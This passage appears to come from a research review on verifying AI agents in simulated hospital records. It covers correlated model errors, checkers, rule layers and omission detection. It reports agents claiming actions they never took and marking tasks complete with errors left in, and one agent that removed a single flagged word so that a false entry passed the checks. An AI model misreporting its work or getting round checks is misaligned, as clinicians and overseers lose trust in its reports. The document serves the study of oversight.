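*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In one collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

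Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that buys its agent and its checker from different suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

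Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. Each grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Random choice may be too low a baseline for these comparisons, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models may favor particular answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the options for 24 models. The largest pattern beyond general skill followed the letters and depended on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved each model's spread of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still shared more confident errors than this baseline predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the sample was small.

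Models' errors also coincide on tasks without answer options, so answer letters can't explain all of the overlap. When small models estimated quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Models from the same family weren't measurably more alike in their errors than other models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and the researchers already knew which was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how difficult the pairs were for a group of weaker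 models hardly changed the correlation.

For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as leading models from the same company (0.42 against 0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. It also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time on their own. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%, so the group with the most independent evidence wasn't the most accurate.

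Correlation can be turned into a miss rate for the formula at the start of this section. If an agent and its checker each go wrong on a share p of cases, the checker goes wrong on this share of the agent's errors:

p + ρ(1 − p)

With an error rate p of 8% and an error correlation of 0.56, a checker would miss about 60% of the agent's wrong orders. An independent checker would miss 8%. Out of 500 wrong orders, the correlated checker would let about 300 through and the independent one 40. The 60% is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues' judges compared written responses, not drug orders. Still, it shows how a checker that is right 92% of the time could miss most of an agent's mistakes.

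### When a correlated check is still useful

One reply is that a check that isn't fully independent is still better than none, especially if it takes few resources to run. The example supports this, since even the check that relies on the outdated medication lists stops 275 of the 500 wrong orders.

Majority voting also reduced failures in the repeat of the 1986 experiment. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting did little to correct the shared geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models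 was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Whether to add another check depends on which errors the existing one misses. Suppose a hospital uses the check in the example, A, and can add either B, which also relies on the medication lists and has the same miss rates as A, or C, which compares orders with pharmacy dispensing records. C misses 10% of the errors caused by outdated lists but 80% of the others. Used alone, each of the three checks would miss 45% of wrong orders. In the table, each check also blocks 2% of the correct orders that reach it, and within each group of errors, one check's misses are unrelated to another's.

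| Check | Wrong orders it stops | Wrong orders left | Correct orders it blocks | Its block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 275 | 225 | 190 | 59% |
| B, added after A | about 62 | about 163 | 186 | 25% |
| C, added after A | 185 | 40 | 186 | 50% |

If A and C missed errors independently, together they would miss 500 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 101, wrong orders. They miss fewer because each catches many of the errors that the other tends to miss. B performs as well as C when tested alone, but adding it to A catches far fewer additional errors and creates just as many false alarms. If the agent made fewer errors, false alarms would make up an even larger share of all alarms.

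Adding more checks like A and B may never solve the problem. Suppose 125 of the incorrect orders caused by outdated lists would pass every checker that reads those lists. They would still get through if the hospital added 20 more such checkers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* describes this limit as a ceiling on reliability set by shared blind spots.

A cheap check can also do harm if it makes people less careful. Suppose a pharmacist working without any software check finds 60% of the 500 wrong orders and misses 200. If check A runs first and she stays just as careful, she finds 60% of the remaining 225 and misses 90. But if she assumes that approved orders are safe and finds only 10% of those 225, she misses about 203, slightly more than when she worked alone.

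## Simulation experiments: AI agents with and without checks

Researchers can measure the effect of a check by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without it. They do this in simulated health records, where a wrong order harms nobody and the researchers already know the right answer. Tests without any added checks also show which mistakes a check would have to catch.

### What agents get wrong on their own

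The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The agent has to find the relevant data, reach a decision, place any orders and write a note. It completes the task only if it passes every checkpoint. A checkpoint might require the record to contain a drug order with the right dose.

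GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three of its runs on only 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, completing 32% in a single attempt, and the best open-weight model completed 19%. The models all date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Averaged across the models, about half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and 19% concerned actions. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on an action, it was usually because they had written the right action in their note but never created the order. This is the "order never placed" error from the potassium example.

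In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 made this error and a worse one. The patient, a 69-year-old woman, had secondary adrenal insufficiency. Her adrenal glands made too little cortisol because steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the hormonal signal that controls them. The agent found this in a note, which it described as "very informative". It then wrote a plan for primary adrenal insufficiency, in which the glands themselves are damaged, and recommended starting fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need and that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

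The plan also listed a cardiology referral that the agent never ordered. The benchmark's commentary calls the referral urgent, but the printed plan makes it conditional on her blood pressure staying poorly controlled for four to six weeks. Failing to order an urgent referral could be dangerous, because a doctor reading the plan might assume the cardiologist was already expecting the patient. As with the missing potassium order, only a check of the record afterwards would have revealed the omission.

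In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what agents say and what they do when booking appointments and managing prescriptions for simulated patients. They ran ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios. The weakest models often reported actions they had never carried out. The strongest failed on safety or on the accuracy of their actions in only 1% to 3% of cases, sometimes because they hadn't verified what a tool returned.

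Triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care, was harder, with pass rates from 32% to 88%. Agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. An agent that does this can book an appointment with every field correct for a patient who should have gone to the emergency department. A panel of language models scored the agents, and its scores were close to those of clinicians in 79% to 93% of comparisons.

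### The Charité experiment

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without checks at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The agents read reports and letters about synthetic patients but didn't interpret any scans. They did one of three jobs: recording what a scan had found and whether anyone had told the referring doctor, preparing the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment), or updating the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

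The team built 48 scenarios, 16 for each job. Every scenario had a clean version with consistent documents. In 43 of them, a second version added a plausible but misleading statement to an outside document. For example, a transfer letter put a patient's collapsed lung on the left when the hospital's own report said it was on the right. The statements contained no instructions to the agent, so the experiment tested ordinary bad information, not an attack. Six agents worked through all 91 variants under three configurations:

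91 variants × 6 agents × 3 configurations = 1,638 episodes

Two of the agents used proprietary models, GPT-6.1-Sol from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic. The other four used open-weight models. MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 ran through an online service, and Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B ran on the hospital's own server. All six received the same careful instructions to preserve the certainty of their sources and to ask for clarification when the records were inconclusive, so the experiment measured what checks add to good instructions.

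In the first, permissions-only configuration, the software confirmed that the agent had the right role, used valid formats and kept to one patient. The second configuration added 11 deterministic rules at the action boundary.

| Subject | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Sources (5 rules) | Every clinical statement cites a source. The source exists in the cited version, the agent has access to it, and it belongs to the same patient and examination. The version is current unless the agent marks the statement as historical. |
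| Report status and visibility (2) | A claim that a report is final, or that the referring doctor can see it, matches the document's metadata. |
| Events (2) | A claimed event, such as a phone call, has an entry in the record, and that entry concerns the same matter. |
| Recipients (1) | The person who receives the summary is authorized and involved in the case. |
| Other status claims (1) | The program rejects any status claim for which no rule exists. |

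These rules test where a statement came from, and none of them interprets what the source text means.

The third configuration added an LLM checker, which reviewed every write action that passed the rules. It looked for exaggerated certainty, reversed negatives, wrong time references, unresolved contradictions and, at the end of the task, important omissions. It received the proposed action, the task and its written policy, all the documents the agent could open, the recorded events and the agent's earlier entries. It didn't receive the correct answers or any hint about which statement was misleading. These inputs were very good by the standard set out in the first section.

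The checker was Gemma-4-31B, running on the hospital's own server. On separate practice scenarios, it had accepted 16 or 17 of 20 scripted correct runs. Another candidate, gpt-oss-120b, was not selected; it had accepted only 8 of the 20 because it applied too strict a standard of completeness. When either layer blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice.

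Three radiologists rated the severity of the typical error in each scenario in advance. They rated it high if the error could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording the wrong side or falsely ruling out a finding. They rated 31 scenarios high and 17 medium. A program without a language model then compared each statement the agent saved with the radiologists' reference answers. The main outcome was the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error in what the agent saved or reported. Independent radiologists did not confirm the program's scoring of the agents, but the team did test the program on scripted correct and incorrect runs.

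### How much the checks helped

The table shows averages across the six agents, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall error rates.

| Configuration | High-severity error, all episodes | Clean version | Misleading version | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Rules and LLM checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

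The two layers together lowered the error rate by 6.2 percentage points, or about a third (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5 points). The rules alone lowered it by 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. A second statistical model of the same data put the odds of an error 21% lower with the rules, with an interval that excluded zero change. The rules probably helped a little, but this experiment is not conclusive. Adding the LLM checker to the rules lowered the error rate by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3).

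All these pooled comparisons are exploratory, because Eminovic and colleagues had planned to analyse each agent separately. In those separate analyses, every interval for high-severity errors included zero. With 48 scenarios, they expected a margin of about 9 points either way for a single agent, which is too wide to detect an effect of 6 points. The pooled reduction from both layers persisted when they left out any one agent.

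The choice of agent seems to have mattered more than the checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes with permissions only, while MiniMax M3, the best of the other agents, made one in 11.5% with both layers. The intervals around these figures overlap. The team also used a Claude model to help draft the scenarios, which might have favored Claude Sonnet 5.5 even though the radiologists revised them.

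The size of the benefit depends on what counts as severe. Many high-severity errors arose because an agent reported a task as complete without sending a required question to a doctor. In one reanalysis, the team downgraded these errors to medium if the agent had mentioned the open question. Averaging the six agents' revised high-severity error rates gives about 12% with permissions only and 8% with both layers. The checks still removed about a third of these errors, but the absolute reduction shrank to under 4 points. Under the original ratings, counting medium-severity errors as well gives averages of 36% without the added checks and 31% with both layers.

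### Reading a misleading document and accepting it

Agents in the experiment appear to have gone wrong mostly because they opened a misleading document and accepted it, rather than because they never opened the relevant one. They opened the altered document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, and the share was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. Of 268 seriously wrong statements they wrote in these episodes, 156 (58%) cited the altered document as a source. MiniMax M3 was an exception because it often made errors without opening the document.

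A rule that forces the agent to look at the record first would therefore prevent few of these errors. Requiring a citation would not help either, because the agents often supplied one.

The team traced 45% of the 502 high-severity errors to the step where the agent wrote its summary and 55% to the completion report, where it declared the task finished. The second share is probably too high, because the team assigned an error to the completion report whenever they couldn't link it to a tool call. Completion is still a good place for a check, since staff have little reason to recheck an entry marked as finished. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a person should confirm before an agent closes a task.

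The errors also clustered in certain scenarios. With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 scenarios, while in three others all six agents did. Models from six developers thus failed on the same cases, which is consistent with the research on shared errors.

### Two pulmonary embolism cases

In one scenario, a routine CT scan of a patient's aorta unexpectedly showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, with signs of heart strain. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the referring doctor. The misleading version added a chest X-ray report from the day before, which described fluid around the lung and noted that someone had reported that finding by phone.

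GLM-5.3, running with both layers, spent its first nine tool calls reading. In the tenth, it tried to save a summary that correctly listed the embolism as not communicated but also listed the fluid seen on the X-ray as "communicated in person". A hurried reader could have concluded that the referring doctor already knew the results of the CT scan. A deterministic rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the statement about the fluid, sent an urgent request for someone to tell the referring doctor about the embolism, and reported the task complete.

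Without the added checks, the same agent had failed to send that request, which was a separate high-severity error. The rule may not be why the agent sent it this time, though, because the rule's message concerned only the X-ray. The agent might have behaved differently on a second run anyway.

In the other case, a rule blocked an entry for too narrow a reason. An automated image analysis had flagged a possible embolism on a new CT scan, and the hospital's report on that scan was still a draft. An outside scan from two days earlier had shown no embolism. An agent wrote that an embolism was "definitely absent", cited the outside scan and described the report as final. The rule blocked the entry because the record showed no final report, so the agent deleted the word "final" and resubmitted the rest. The revised entry passed both the rules and the LLM checker, and the record now stated that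 an embolism was absent when the patient may well have had one.

Of the 170 episodes in which the checks correctly blocked at least one action, 41 (24%) still ended with a high-severity error. An error message that names one fault can lead an agent to fix that fault and leave a more dangerous one in place.

### Statements that satisfy every rule

These results are consistent with the Carnegie Mellon experiment, where violations fell to zero because the same code defined and blocked them. At the Charité, radiologists defined the errors separately, and many of those errors broke no rule. The revised embolism entry cited a real document that the agent was allowed to use, and it didn't state the report's status. The entry was false because a clot can form in two days, which no rule covered.

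A hospital could add a rule that an older scan can't exclude a finding on a newer one, which would catch this case but not the letter that named the wrong lung. The coverage figures for requirements are therefore a poor guide to the share of harmful errors that rules will prevent. In the pooled results, the rules removed about one in seven episodes with high-severity errors, and possibly none.

The LLM checker can compare meanings, and it did best when the record plainly contradicted the agent. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to mark the investigation of a lung nodule as complete, although the nodule had grown from 12 to 17 mm and the latest report recommended a biopsy. The agent cited a quotation that wasn't in the report, which the checker detected. The agent then quoted the report accurately, but the checker blocked the entry because a recommended biopsy meant that the investigation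 wasn't over, and the agent's third attempt was correct.

It did less well when nothing directly contradicted the misleading statement. In another scenario, a family doctor's letter said that, according to the patient, another clinic had done the recommended MRI scan and found nothing wrong. No report of the scan was available, so the follow-up should have stayed open. Four of the six agents made a high-severity error with permissions only, and three still did with both layers.

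### The cost of the blocks

With both layers on, the checks blocked 595 actions, of which 191 were wrong, a block precision of 32%. The rules alone reached 36%, and half of their unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejects any status claim without a defined test. Precision also depended on the agent. Of the actions the rules blocked, 11 of 15 were wrong for Gemma-4-31B, compared with 4 of 35 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made fewer errors.

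The 404 unnecessary blocks occurred across 546 episodes. If both layers prevented a high-severity error in about 6% of those episodes, or roughly 34, there were about 12 unnecessary blocks for each episode with a prevented error. Task success didn't fall, because the agents could revise and resubmit. The burden would be much greater if each block went to a doctor.

In some episodes, agents also avoided an error by leaving the work undone. In the collapsed-lung scenario, the checks blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, each time without good reason. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but it never saved the summary.

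A more capable checker didn't solve either problem. The team replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for the two agents that ran locally. Sonnet blocked 135 actions instead of 240, with similar precision (28% against 32%). The rate of high-severity errors was 2.1 points higher, but the interval ran from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Eminovic and colleagues think the remaining errors involve misleading content that looks well supported, which a stronger model may accept just as readily.

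The two local agents also ran three times each, which shows how much the outcomes varied by chance. Repeated runs agreed on whether an episode contained a high-severity error in 87.5% to 89.3% of cases. That sounds high, but most episodes had no such error, so two unrelated sets of runs would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

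In the study, agreement between runs, corrected for chance (κ), was between 0.59 and 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement. For example, κ is 0.6 if runs agree 88% of the time and chance alone would produce 70% agreement. Roughly one episode in eight or nine changed its result between runs, so no single episode proves that a check worked. Across complete runs, however, adding safeguards never increased the number of high-severity errors.

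### When the tools fail

The Charité agents used tools that worked properly, but real hospital software times out, returns old results and occasionally mixes up patients. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in tasks from MedAgentBench. Unlike the original benchmark, their version saves the agent's orders, so they could inspect the record afterwards. They counted a run as successful only if the answer was right, the record contained the required changes and the agent had made no forbidden ones.

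The time-out is the most instructive fault because the agent can't tell from the server's reply whether its order was saved. Suppose an agent orders 40 mEq of potassium and the server replies that the outcome is unknown. If the server saved the order before the failure, a second attempt creates a duplicate. If it didn't, the patient has no order until somebody tries again.

MedGuard is a program between the agent and the server that resolves this by reading the record. It searches for matching orders before it sends the new one and searches again after a time-out:

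```
one new matching order     → treat the order as placed
no new matching order      → send the order once more
several, or search failed  → leave the outcome unresolved
```

It also retrieves fresh results, confirms that they belong to the right patient, and discards those without a final status.

Across nine set-ups of small open-weight models, agents without MedGuard failed in 32% to 68% of the runs with a fault, although they could solve the same tasks when the tools worked. MedGuard raised the success rate on these tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points. MedGuard also never produced a duplicate order in the 60 tests per set-up where the server had saved the order before timing out. For one model, a simple program that retried after every failure produced 51 duplicates.

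These gains are much larger than the Charité's, but the experiments posed different problems. MedGuard could fetch the correct potassium result because it was still in the record. In the Charité's experiment, a second query would not have shown whether to trust an outside doctor's letter. Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard for the same kinds of fault they planted, so the figures don't show how much it would help with the faults that occur in a hospital.

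The experiments also tested whether the agents could do this work themselves. Some agents received a checklist for verifying patients, results and uncertain orders, while others received the extra evidence without a program to act on it.

| Model | No help | Checklist | Extra evidence | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
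| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

The checklist helped only one of these three models, and the extra evidence added little for the other two. The program did better because it acted on the evidence itself. With a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. Larger models might make better use of a checklist, but none of the models tested had more than about 20 billion parameters.

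A higher success rate didn't always mean fewer forbidden changes to the record. Each set-up had 202 runs that required an action. With MedGuard, the number of these runs that left a forbidden change fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. Llama and Phi were also the weakest models when nothing went wrong. MedGuard may have helped them get past a fault and reach the point where they could place a wrong order.

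The opposite happened to Qwen3.5 on another set of tasks. Its forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero, but its completed tasks fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, a drop that counting only unsafe changes would have missed. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. The agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the orders.

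MedGuard's method also assumes that a saved order appears in the record immediately and that nobody else is placing the same order. When Zhan and colleagues hid a saved order from the next search, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs. Under its rules, MedGuard treats an order it can't find as never placed and sends it again.

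## Tests of AI checkers on planted errors

The Charité experiment measured a whole system, in which agents made their own errors and revised their work after each block. To measure a checker by itself, researchers plant one known error in a copy of a correct trajectory, a method called fault injection. The checker reviews the copy and the original separately, and its review of the original shows how it behaves when nothing is wrong.

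### Why a detection rate can mislead

The obvious measure of a checker is its detection rate, the share of faulty copies that it flags. But a checker that flags everything detects 100% of errors and is useless. Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the flags on the originals:

Δ = (share of faulty copies flagged) − (share of their originals flagged)

Δ is the share of faulty copies a checker flags minus the share of originals it flags. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that can't tell copies from originals scores 0. Suppose one checker flags 90 of 100 faulty copies and 80 of the 100 originals, while another flags 60 faulty copies and 5 originals. The first catches more of the faulty copies, but its Δ is 0.10, compared with 0.55 for the second.

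*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a checker can flag nearly every faulty run without being able to tell faulty runs from correct ones. The tests used 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted error, all from a simulated customer service desk where a scripted agent confirms that a customer is entitled to a refund before paying it. A small model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run. Its 400 verdicts contained only 15 different explanations.

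When a model with 14 billion parameters received only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it flagged cases with planted errors and their matching originals equally often, so its Δ was zero. Its detection rates still looked more believable, at 34% to 76% for four types of error that did not change the reply. The model was reacting to the kind of request, and it flagged most ordinary full-price refunds whether or not they contained an error. On a newer version of the software that runs it, the model flagged only 20% to 26% of these errors with the same prompt. The detection rate fell by up to 54 points, although the checker was no worse at finding errors.

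To detect these errors reliably, the same model needed to see every step and be told to check each one. Under those conditions, it flagged all 200 errors and none of the 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on these errors was 0.69.

### What a checker needs to see

Ghafouri used the same method on health records, with MedAgentBench's 300 tasks and 15 extra ones about replacing potassium or magnesium. Two open-weight agents ran every task twice. She kept a run as an original only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of fixed rules, and she used scripted solutions where good runs were scarce. This gave 193 originals, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts. From them she made 416 faulty copies covering eight types of error. She also made 60 copies with harmless changes, such as fields in a different order, to test whether the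 checkers were simply reacting to edits.

Six open-weight models reviewed all these trajectories under eight combinations of evidence and instructions and gave 32,112 verdicts. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The table shows the six models' average results when they were told to examine each step.

| What the checker receives | Δ, errors that leave the answer unchanged | Δ, errors that change the answer | Correct runs flagged |
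|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the checkers saw only the final answer, they could not tell runs with planted errors from correct runs. Given a general instruction to judge whether the task was done correctly and safely, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did no better on errors that changed the answer, such as an invented potassium value, because they had no record to compare the answer with.

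Showing the checker the record's responses raised Δ by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for invented values. It also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%, probably because the checker could use the laboratory result to confirm that a correct order was justified. Changing the instructions but not the evidence moved Δ by at most 0.10.

Showing the checker the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it lowered the detection of invented values by 0.18. A fluent explanation may make a wrong value look as if someone has already checked it. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges on real runs of web-browsing agents, describes a case of this kind in which the judge accepted that an agent had bought a box of cereal when it hadn't completed the purchase. A hospital should therefore test whether its checker works better without the agent's reasoning before including it.

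### Rules and models miss different errors

Ghafouri also ran her fixed rules on the faulty copies. The next table compares the rules' detection rates with those of the six LLM checkers, which received the full trajectory.

| Planted error | Copies | Fixed rules | LLM checkers, average | Majority of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
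| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Invented value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rules caught every error in five of the eight categories, but they caught none of the wrong codes because no rule covered them. The LLM checkers caught some errors in every category, but they were less reliable than the rules on errors that a rule can define exactly. Some gaps in the rules would be easy to close. For example, the earlier program for the potassium order rejects any unit other than mEq, so it would catch 40 mg.

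Combining the two methods, so that a trajectory was flagged if either the rules or a majority of the LLM checkers flagged it, caught 97% of the errors. In every category except invented values, at least one method caught every error, so the dozen or so errors that both missed must all have been invented values, about one in five of that type. In a sample of 40 verdicts that accepted a trajectory as safe, nine explanations noted that the reported value contradicted the record but treated the discrepancy as unimportant. A rule that compares the two numbers can't make that mistake, but it has to identify which number in a sentence is the laboratory result.

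The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors using reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have. It still accepted all 38 trajectories with a skipped laboratory check, because it checks the orders and those were correct.

The 97% has no matching false-alarm rate because Ghafouri had used the same rules to select the originals, so the rules couldn't flag any of them. A rule from Mohammadi's study shows why a false-alarm rate matters. The rule, which required the agent's tool calls to follow a fixed sequence, caught all 50 errors of the type it was written for and flagged no correct scripted runs. When a language model controlled the agent instead, the rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that the other rules had passed.

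Medical training didn't make a checker safer. MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other checker missed any. Nine cases are too few to estimate a precise miss rate, but a hospital can't assume that a medically tuned model will spot a dangerous dose.

Combining all six checkers raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single checker, to about 0.85, because they largely missed the same errors, as expected from the research on shared errors. For invented values, the majority vote did worse than the average checker (35% versus 49%). A majority vote misses an error when most checkers miss it, even if a few find it.

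Asking one checker several times does not help if it misses the same error each time. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter model, which tripled the running time and brought no measurable gain. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 replies that contained an invented promise, and in 32 of those 42, none of the three verdicts had flagged the promise.

### False alarms when errors are rare

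More than two-thirds of Mohammadi's and Ghafouri's test trajectories were faulty or edited. On a ward, most orders should be correct, and then even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false warnings than real ones. If p is the share of orders that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest checker's warnings are correct when 1% of trajectories are faulty, and 63% when 5% are faulty. These figures match the results for Gemma 3 27B, which caught 85% of the planted errors and flagged about 2.6% of the original trajectories. If an agent placed 10,000 orders and 100 were wrong, this checker would catch 85 of the wrong orders and flag about 257 of the 9,900 correct ones.

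The same calculation for other checkers in the study gives a different ranking from Δ.

| Checker | Δ | Wrong orders caught, out of 100 | Correct orders flagged, out of 9,900 | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96 | about 1,390 | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89 | about 500 | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85 | about 260 | 25% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71 | about 100 | 42% |

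The checker with the lowest Δ in the table, gpt-oss 20B, has the most trustworthy warnings, but it lets 29 wrong orders through. gpt-oss 120B lets only four through but interrupts someone about 1,480 times. That many interruptions could cause the alert fatigue that doctors developed with ordering systems, unless blocked orders went back to the agent before reaching a person.

These estimates are rough because they depend on very few false alarms. The 1% false-alarm rate for gpt-oss 20B comes from one or two flags among the 193 originals. Mohammadi's best checker raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, as few as 55% of its warnings might be real.

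An update can change how often the agent makes errors, so a hospital needs to repeat this calculation after each one.

### Errors that leave nothing to find

Omissions are hard to detect because there is no wrong text to point to. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, often leave things out. In three published audits, omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM checkers can find omissions.

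The researchers first needed notes with nothing important missing. They couldn't use notes written by clinicians, because an automated audit found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 notes examined. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note until it matched. They then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered a statement in others, producing 298 omissions and 202 other errors. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed inspection. Most of the rest failed because the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere or no longer read naturally.

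The paired score is the chance that a checker rates the faulty note below its original, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals (1 + Δ) / 2, where Δ is the share of faulty notes flagged minus the share of originals flagged. Eight checkers based on the same GPT model scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When the best checker received one note at a time, as it would in a clinic, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Rewording the question, asking it eight times or having software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable checker at the settings tested.

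What helped was to turn the open question "is anything missing?" into a series of closed ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes unsupported facts and grades how serious it would be to leave each one out.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

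This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes, and it cost $0.45 per note. A second method used a single prompt that instructed the model to do the listing and checking and gave it enough room to reason. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes, for about $0.05 per note. The longer procedure identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, whereas the single prompt returns only a low score.

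Asking closed questions helped more than supplying the list. In one comparison, an ordinary checker's paired score rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the list but still asked for one overall score. It rose to 0.79 with separate answers for each fact. How the software combined those answers also mattered. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, so a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

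Even the better method misses most omissions, and the longer procedure is worse than ordinary checkers at spotting invented content, so a hospital would need to run both. Neither method can reliably detect when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note, and the rule caught none of 57 such cases. These errors are less serious than complete omissions, but they could still mislead a doctor who reads only the allergy section.

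An order that an agent never placed is also an omission. The LLM checkers in Ghafouri's study found 80% of these, a far higher rate than for omissions in clinical notes, probably because the agent's answer claimed that the action was done and the checkers could compare that claim with the tool calls. Checkers have no claim to compare when an agent forgets an action and never mentions it. As with notes, a hospital could have software list every order and referral in the care plan and look for each one in the record.

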